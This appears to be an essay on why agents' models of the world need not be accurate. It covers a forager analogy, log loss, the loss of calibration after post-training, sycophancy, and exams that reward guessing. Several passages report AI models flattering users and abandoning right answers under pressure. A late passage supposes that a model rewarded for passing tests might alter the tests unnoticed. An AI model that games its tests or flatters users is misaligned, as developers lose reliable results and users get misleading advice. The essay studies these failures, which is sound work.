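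Tschantz and colleagues conclude that such models support adaptive behaviour because of their "departure from veridicality", not just in spite of it. The results don't establish this. The explorers also reached the source with their accurate models once they had learned enough, so the errors weren't useful in themselves but were a side effect of not spending time on actions that an agent seldom needs. Tschantz and colleagues also count the agents' built-in expectation of facing the source as a useful false belief. But this expectation is a preference expressed as a probability, and every agent had it in the test, so the comparison can't show that it helped.

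They also found that the agents that sought only their preferred observation had the least accurate models, but were the best at predicting the results of actions they chose themselves. These predictions were easy for the agents that always tumbled.

### Models of what is not there

Philosophers who believe in representations often accept that a fielder may not need one while the ball is in view. In 1994 Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that the harder cases are those where an agent has to deal with something absent or merely possible. Wilson mentions a version of this criticism that contrasts catching a fly ball with imagining catching one. Even a fielder on the pitch has to decide whether a ball is worth chasing. Postma, Smith and colleagues concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (2017) that people don't use optical acceleration cancellation to judge this.

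Supporters of Gibson have answered some arguments for internal models. Nerve signals take time, so many researchers thought that the brain must predict where a fast-moving hand will be to be able to guide it. *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* (Bingham, 2021) describes models of reaching that have no internal model and remain stable despite the delay because they use information about time instead of distance. But in reaching, the person can see the target.

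Tool use is harder to explain in this way. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans would take a suitable tool away with them and bring it back as much as 14 hours later to get food from an apparatus. The apparatus was not in the room where they slept, so they couldn't have been reacting to the sight of it. They may merely have learned to value the tool, but that explanation works less well the more novel the situation is.

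For example, the forager might fill her waterskin out of habit before crossing a dry plain. But if a traveller tells her that the plain's only spring has dried up, she will fill two, even though the pool in front of her looks the same and she has never crossed without the spring. To do this, she has to combine the traveller's news with what she knows about the distance and her thirst. *Born to act* similarly distinguishes reflexes that bring about an expected sensation now from planning, which needs a model of what actions will lead to later.

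The forager's body determines which facts about the plain she needs to know. She needs to know about the spring because of how far she can walk without water, and a camel wouldn't. But once she relies on a model of the plain, its accuracy matters more than the accuracy of what a fielder perceives while chasing a ball. A fielder who starts running the wrong way can see within a second that tan α is changing too fast, and turn round. If the forager is wrong about the spring, she may not find out until she is two days from the nearest water.

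## What systems trained on text are optimised for

The forager learned from a traveller that the plain's only spring had dried up, and she could have walked there to check. A language model learns nearly everything from text, and for most of its training it can't check any of what it reads. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers change how it behaves, usually with example conversations and then with rewards for answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. The two stages have different objectives, and neither objective is truth about the world.

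### Accuracy about text

During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its penalty, called the logarithmic score or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Because this is a proper scoring rule, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows.

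Suppose that 70 per cent of the passages that discuss whether running water is always safe to drink say that it is, which is a myth. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

A model that assigns the myth a probability of only 0.01, as a well-informed doctor might, has an average penalty of about 3.23. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards 0.7, which is accurate as the probability that a passage will repeat the myth but much too high as the probability that the myth is true.

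The model can do better by taking account of who is writing. Suppose 75 of every 100 passages are travellers' tales and 25 are medical guides, and that 68 of the tales and 2 of the guides repeat the myth. If the model gives the myth a probability of 0.91 in a tale and 0.08 in a guide, its average penalty falls from 0.61 to 0.30. So log loss rewards a model for distinguishing careful writers from careless ones, but gives no extra reward for being right about which of them to believe.

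Models' output can also change the text that later models are trained on. If half of the passages on this subject in a later training set came from a model that always gave the most likely answer, the myth's share would rise from 70 to 85 per cent, and so would the probability that the best predictor assigns to it.

### Which differences in the world leave a trace in text

Text still carries a lot of information about the world, since people write different things when the facts are different. In the preprint *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) works out how much of this information a model must keep to minimise log loss. He extends his theory of ecologically veridical perception from animals to language models, treating each context that the model has to continue as a task.

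Let W be the state of the world, C the context and Y the next token. For a model that keeps some world states apart and merges others, the lowest possible average loss is

H(Y | C, W) + the penalty for merging

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty about the next token, which would remain even if the model knew both the context and the state of the world. The second term measures how much the next-token probabilities of the merged states differ from their average. It is zero exactly when the model merges only states that the training text never distinguishes.

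Suppose that pools are equally likely to be fed by a spring or by rain, and that visitors who describe the water call spring water cold 80 per cent of the time and rainwater cold 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise call it warm. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of pool has an average loss of 0.50 when it predicts this word. A model that merges them can do no better than give "cold" a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69, which is 0.19 higher. If only one context in a thousand concerns the water's temperature, and the rest of the text is the same for both kinds of pool, merging them raises the average loss by about 0.0002.

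A penalty this small may not be enough to preserve the distinction. Dalla Riva also considers a model under pressure to be simple, whose loss rises by an amount β for each unit of information it keeps about the world. If β is 0.01, keeping two equally likely kinds of pool apart adds about 0.007 to the loss, so the distinction is worth keeping only if more than about one context in 28 depends on it. He does not claim that real training adds exactly this term, but he suggests that some important distinctions, such as whether a proof is valid or a program is correct, affect the next token only weakly and would be among the first the model drops.

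If no text distinguishes two states, the model can merge them without predicting text any worse. Suppose two kinds of pool smell different, but nobody has ever written anything that depends on the smell. An agent that can smell might tell them apart at once, as Dalla Riva notes about agents with other senses, but a model with perfect log loss need not represent the difference. The same applies to the truth of a claim. If medical guides would state that running water is always safe only if it were true, then tracking the facts helps the model predict what the guides contain. But if every writer would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, the model could not learn from the text whether it was true.

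The theorem describes the best loss that a set of distinctions allows, and real training may not reach it. Dalla Riva's experiments use very small models, which he compares to laboratory organisms, so that he can calculate all the relevant quantities. In one experiment, models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well than those languages, and did worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an unknown script. The models also disagreed with each other more on Italian and Finnish, and most on the Voynich manuscript.

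In another experiment, he trained models to predict computer code and varied how much of it kept its brackets. He then measured how much better they predicted correct code than code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 for models that had never seen brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the code had them and 0.78 when all of it did. Nobody told the models which code was correct, so the experiment supports the claim that prediction can teach a model a distinction the text contains. It doesn't show how often this happens in large models trained on ordinary writing.

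### Whether models converge on one picture of reality

If different models need the same distinctions, they might end up with similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

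In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that part of the apparent convergence is measurement error. A network represents each image or caption as a long list of numbers, and researchers compare networks by how similarly they arrange the same items. Some common measures give higher scores to networks with longer lists, even when the lists are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances to match by luck. More capable networks usually have longer lists and more layers, so their scores would rise even without convergence.

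To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and recalculate the score each time. They choose a threshold that the shuffled scores seldom exceed, then rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1. For example, if the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

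Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. One measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. But the number of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models share kept a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

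*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, since the local measure depended on which items were related and the overall measures also depended on how far apart they were. The paper links all the items by the shortest possible network of connections and counts the connections two models share. On this measure, agreement across the whole arrangement also grows with capability after correction, but it weakens when the lengths of the connections have to match as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers, and so considers overall convergence an open question.

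These results fit Dalla Riva's theorem quite well. If two models reach the lowest possible loss on the same text and are as simple as that allows, they must merge exactly the same world states. But the theorem does not determine how far apart they place the states they distinguish.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on the same writing will learn the same myths. Agreement between an image model and a text model is better evidence. Photographs don't depend on what people say about their subjects, so if both models group things in the same way, the most likely reason is that those things have something in common. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and both models could reflect those choices.

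### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Log loss encourages this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that if a model's probabilities for some large group of answers were too high, scaling them all down would reduce its loss. A model trained close to its lowest achievable loss should therefore have no such error.

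A calibrated base model can still make many false statements, because it generates text by sampling from its own probabilities. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may reasonably give each date a probability of 1/365, but whatever date it writes is almost certain to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter a fact that was not in its training text. They add that a system could in principle avoid such errors by using a database and a calculator to answer the questions they cover and saying "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be a bad model of text, since people write about much more than that.

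Post-training usually makes calibration worse. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual queries. It uses expected calibration error, a standard measure of the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that was 90 per cent confident of every answer and right 64 per cent of the time would have an error of 0.26. Post-training raised the error from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base models made only 38 to 104 errors with high confidence, while the post-trained models often gave a probability of 0.95 or more to invented answers.

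These two models are small and date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for the largest current systems, but the direction of the change is less doubtful. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested three ways of asking models for their confidence and found post-trained models significantly worse calibrated with each, with or without the usual chat format. To test one possible cause, the experimenters also show a model a question with an answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident when the same answer appears as their own. Who gave an answer does not affect whether it is true, so a system optimised only for accuracy would need information showing that its own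 answers were more reliable than users' to justify the difference.

The probabilities inside a model matter less to most users than the words it uses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so hedging is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. If we picked a right and a wrong answer at random and guessed that the more hesitant one was wrong, we would be correct about 56 per cent of the time. The study also includes questions that don't identify their subject, such as when "the bridge" opened. Of 471 attempts to answer such questions, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

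This overconfidence is partly a fault in how models report their confidence, which developers can correct afterwards. *BAS* (2026) tests models' stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the calibration error is typically between 60 and 90 per cent. The correction replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy of similarly confident answers on a separate set of questions, while keeping the confidences in the same order. If answers given with 95 per cent confidence were right 20 per cent of the time, 95 becomes 20. This reduces the error to a few per cent, as long as new questions resemble those used to make the correction. *BaseCal* (2026) instead uses the base model's probabilities to correct those of its post-trained version.

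A predictor can have a low calibration error without knowing much. If a fifth of the pools in a district are foul, a forager who gives each one a 0.2 chance of being foul is perfectly calibrated, although she can't tell one pool from another. So the drop in calibration after post-training doesn't show that the model has lost knowledge. It happens because the model is no longer optimised to predict text, and its probabilities no longer estimate which text is likely to come next.

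### Pleasing the user

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is rewarded for answers that the second model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, and that training passes this preference on. People also like to hear that they are right, which can encourage sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's opinion. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users so much.

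Agreeing with a user is not always a mistake, since the user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that a pool is clean, and a user who is right 60 per cent of the time about such things says that it is foul. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is clean fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 2.7 to 1

This is a credence of about 0.73, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. It should change its answer only if the user is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

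In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three leading models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58.2 per cent of cases, from wrong to right in 43.5 per cent and from right to wrong in 14.7 per cent. The 14.7 per cent is a better measure of harm than the total, because most of the changes were improvements. However, a model could also change to the right answer for a bad reason.

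Sycophancy is easier to see when models are compared with people. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who had talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also rated the sycophantic answers higher and trusted the model more. Training that uses such ratings as rewards will favour the behaviour that misleads people.

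Sycophancy can also affect a model's reasoning. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post from a research fellowship programme, describes a test in which the user supports a false answer without giving a reason, and that answer is easier to argue for than the true one. Models that reason in writing before they answer did worse in this test, and were less likely to mention the better but less obvious points on the other side. The post notes that a model might have considered these points without writing them down. If it did not, the problem goes beyond telling users what they want to hear, because the model never reached the truth.

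### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining overconfidence on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so always guessing gives the best expected score. Guessing someone's birthday at random, for example, has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give it less than a fair answer containing errors.

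Their remedy is to tell the model what a mistake will cost. Each question would come with a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's credence in its answer is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. It is the same sum that set the threshold for believing something when truths and errors have different weights. For a target of 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for 0.9 it is 9. (For 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

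Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a credence of 0.95 in each of 60 answers and 0.3 in each of the other 40, and these credences are well calibrated. If it answers every question, it can expect to get 57 right in the first group and 12 in the second.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers all 100 questions | Says "I don't know" to the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 57 |
| 3 (a target of 0.75) | −24 | 48 |

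With no penalty, the model that guesses scores higher, and developers who choose between models by their scores will keep it. With a penalty of 3, it loses 84 points for its 28 wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues want to add such targets to the well-known tests, because a separate test for honesty would do little while all the others reward guessing. They also want the target stated in the question, so that a model can adjust to it and the same model could be best at every target. If the target is hidden, which model is best depends on the unannounced choice of target.

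The proposal removes the incentive to guess, but it only tests whether a model's confidence is above or below a target. If the target is 75%, a model that is 76% confident and one that is 99% confident would both answer and get the same score. Varying the target across questions would reveal more. Developers could also ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports doing this with questions about future events, using the Brier score as the reward. The training improved both the models' calibration and their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Training them to imitate examples also improved that ability but worsened their calibration. So reinforcement learning does not have to damage calibration, but it does when the reward doesn't depend on calibration.

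This method requires questions whose answers someone can eventually check, so it can't be applied directly to philosophy or to advice about a quarrel, where raters' opinions are often the only score available.

### Definitions of truth-seeking AI

Some people want to require language models to seek truth, so truth-seeking has to be defined. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set two principles for the models US federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to favour what the order calls ideological dogmas.

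The order sets a standard for answers. It doesn't require truth to be the model's objective, and a model that gave true answers only because they earned rewards could comply. The part about uncertainty is more demanding than it may look, since most wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* contained no hedge. The two principles can also conflict. If the evidence favours one party's view, an accurate answer may look partisan to the other party, and someone has to decide which principle applies. On such questions, a buyer's judgement of what is true may be no more neutral than the model's.

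The forum post on truth-seeking looks instead at how a model reasons, and argues that a truth-seeking model can use reasoning to challenge what it absorbed in training. Its example is a chatbot trained on sixteenth-century church texts and asked whether Copernicus is right. The chatbot might say no because the Pope disagrees, and it would be honest if its reasoning had led it there. A truth-seeking chatbot would reason that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's opinion. This answers the problem of the popular myth, where a model can be honest about what it has learned and still be wrong.

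But a model should not challenge everything it has learned, and saying that it should do so when this leads towards the truth requires a way to recognise the truth. The post therefore lists seven things that truth-seeking is not:

- hiding confusion about basic concepts behind technical detail
- caring too much about being acceptable
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- sycophancy that affects the model's reasoning
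- inconsistent beliefs
- statements too vague to test

Some of these are easier to measure because researchers don't need to know the right answers. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule expects her credence to stay the same on average. So if models that begin with a credence above one half regularly become more confident after reasoning, they have a confirmation bias. Researchers can also measure consistency by checking how well a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to others. But a model that consistently believed whatever the Pope said would pass that test whether or not he was right.

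The post checks its measure of consistency against ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and finds that they agree well. This is odd evidence for a measure of truth-seeking, because these votes also reward confidence and flattery. The post explains one of its results by saying that pretraining optimises for truth and instruction tuning for people's preferences. The claim about instruction tuning seems right, but pretraining optimises for truth only where most of the relevant writers aim for it.

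If the seven failures had a common cause, reducing one should reduce the others. The post found little sign of this. About half the time, training a model on one measure had no effect on another or made it worse. When the researchers varied the models' instructions, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at judging academic papers. The post calls its results preliminary, and concludes that truth-seeking is a cluster of loosely related qualities. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a truth-seeking machine by rewarding whatever looks like truth-seeking. It doesn't refute the simpler definition, on which the final objective is to have accurate beliefs, but it suggests that nobody yet has a single test for that objective, which Musk's truth-seeking AI and Bengio's Scientist AI would both need.

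### Bodies, actions and consequences

A body gives an agent senses, lets it act, and makes it suffer from its mistakes. A system could have some of these advantages without the others, so the lack of a body is too broad an explanation for why language models fall short.

The senses matter because they can distinguish states that no text distinguishes. But a model can benefit from a measurement without having senses of its own. If every writer has described two pools in the same words, and someone then puts a chemical sensor in each and sends the readings to the model, the text it receives about the two pools will differ.

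Many language models also act by searching the web, writing and running programs, and changing files, and they receive the results as text. Running a new program shows whether it works, even though nobody has written about it. The model can also change one line and run the program again, the kind of intervention that distinguishes cause from correlation. Acting through software therefore gives a model evidence that reading can't, at least about things software can reach. In ordinary use, though, the model's weights stay fixed, so the results are available only while they remain in the text it is processing, unless it saves a note or its developers use them in later training.

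Kalai and colleagues suggest that the third advantage, bearing the consequences, is the important one. They write that people learn to admit uncertainty in the "school of hard knocks", while language models are always taking exams. They propose imitating those consequences with a penalty for mistakes. The forager gained 10 from clean water and lost 30 from foul water, so she should drink only when her credence that a pool is clean is above 0.75. An exam with a target of 0.75 deducts 3 points for each mistake, which gives a model the same reason for caution as the forager, even though it has no body.

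However, a grader can only penalise mistakes that it recognises. A rater who believes that running water is always safe will reward a model for agreeing, and the more the model learns from that reward, the more firmly it will repeat the myth. Foul water, by contrast, makes the forager ill even if everyone in her district believes it is clean, so it can correct an error they all share. Likewise, a crash can show that a program doesn't work even if every expert thought it would.

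Learning from real consequences doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. The forager who fled from every rustle did well without any belief about how common predators were. An agent can also learn to fake the signs of success. A model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might change the tests, much as some rats chose brain stimulation over food. The rats starved, but if nobody notices the altered tests, the model gets its reward and its developers may copy the model.

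A living thing also has its own condition to maintain, which active inference represents as a preference, but a language model has nothing comparable. Dalla Riva points out that models do face a kind of selection, because developers keep, copy and modify those that do well in tests and with users, and abandon the rest. This selection could preserve distinctions that predicting text rewards only weakly, such as whether a program is correct, but it could equally preserve flattery if tests and users reward it.

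So whether a system has a body matters less than whether its rewards and penalties depend on the facts or on somebody's opinion of its answers. A base model never acts and suffers nothing from its mistakes, yet it is usually better calibrated than the assistant its developers make from it, which does receive rewards and penalties. A forager paid by travellers for telling them what they hoped to hear about the next pool would have a body, but would also have an incentive to tell them so even when it was false.
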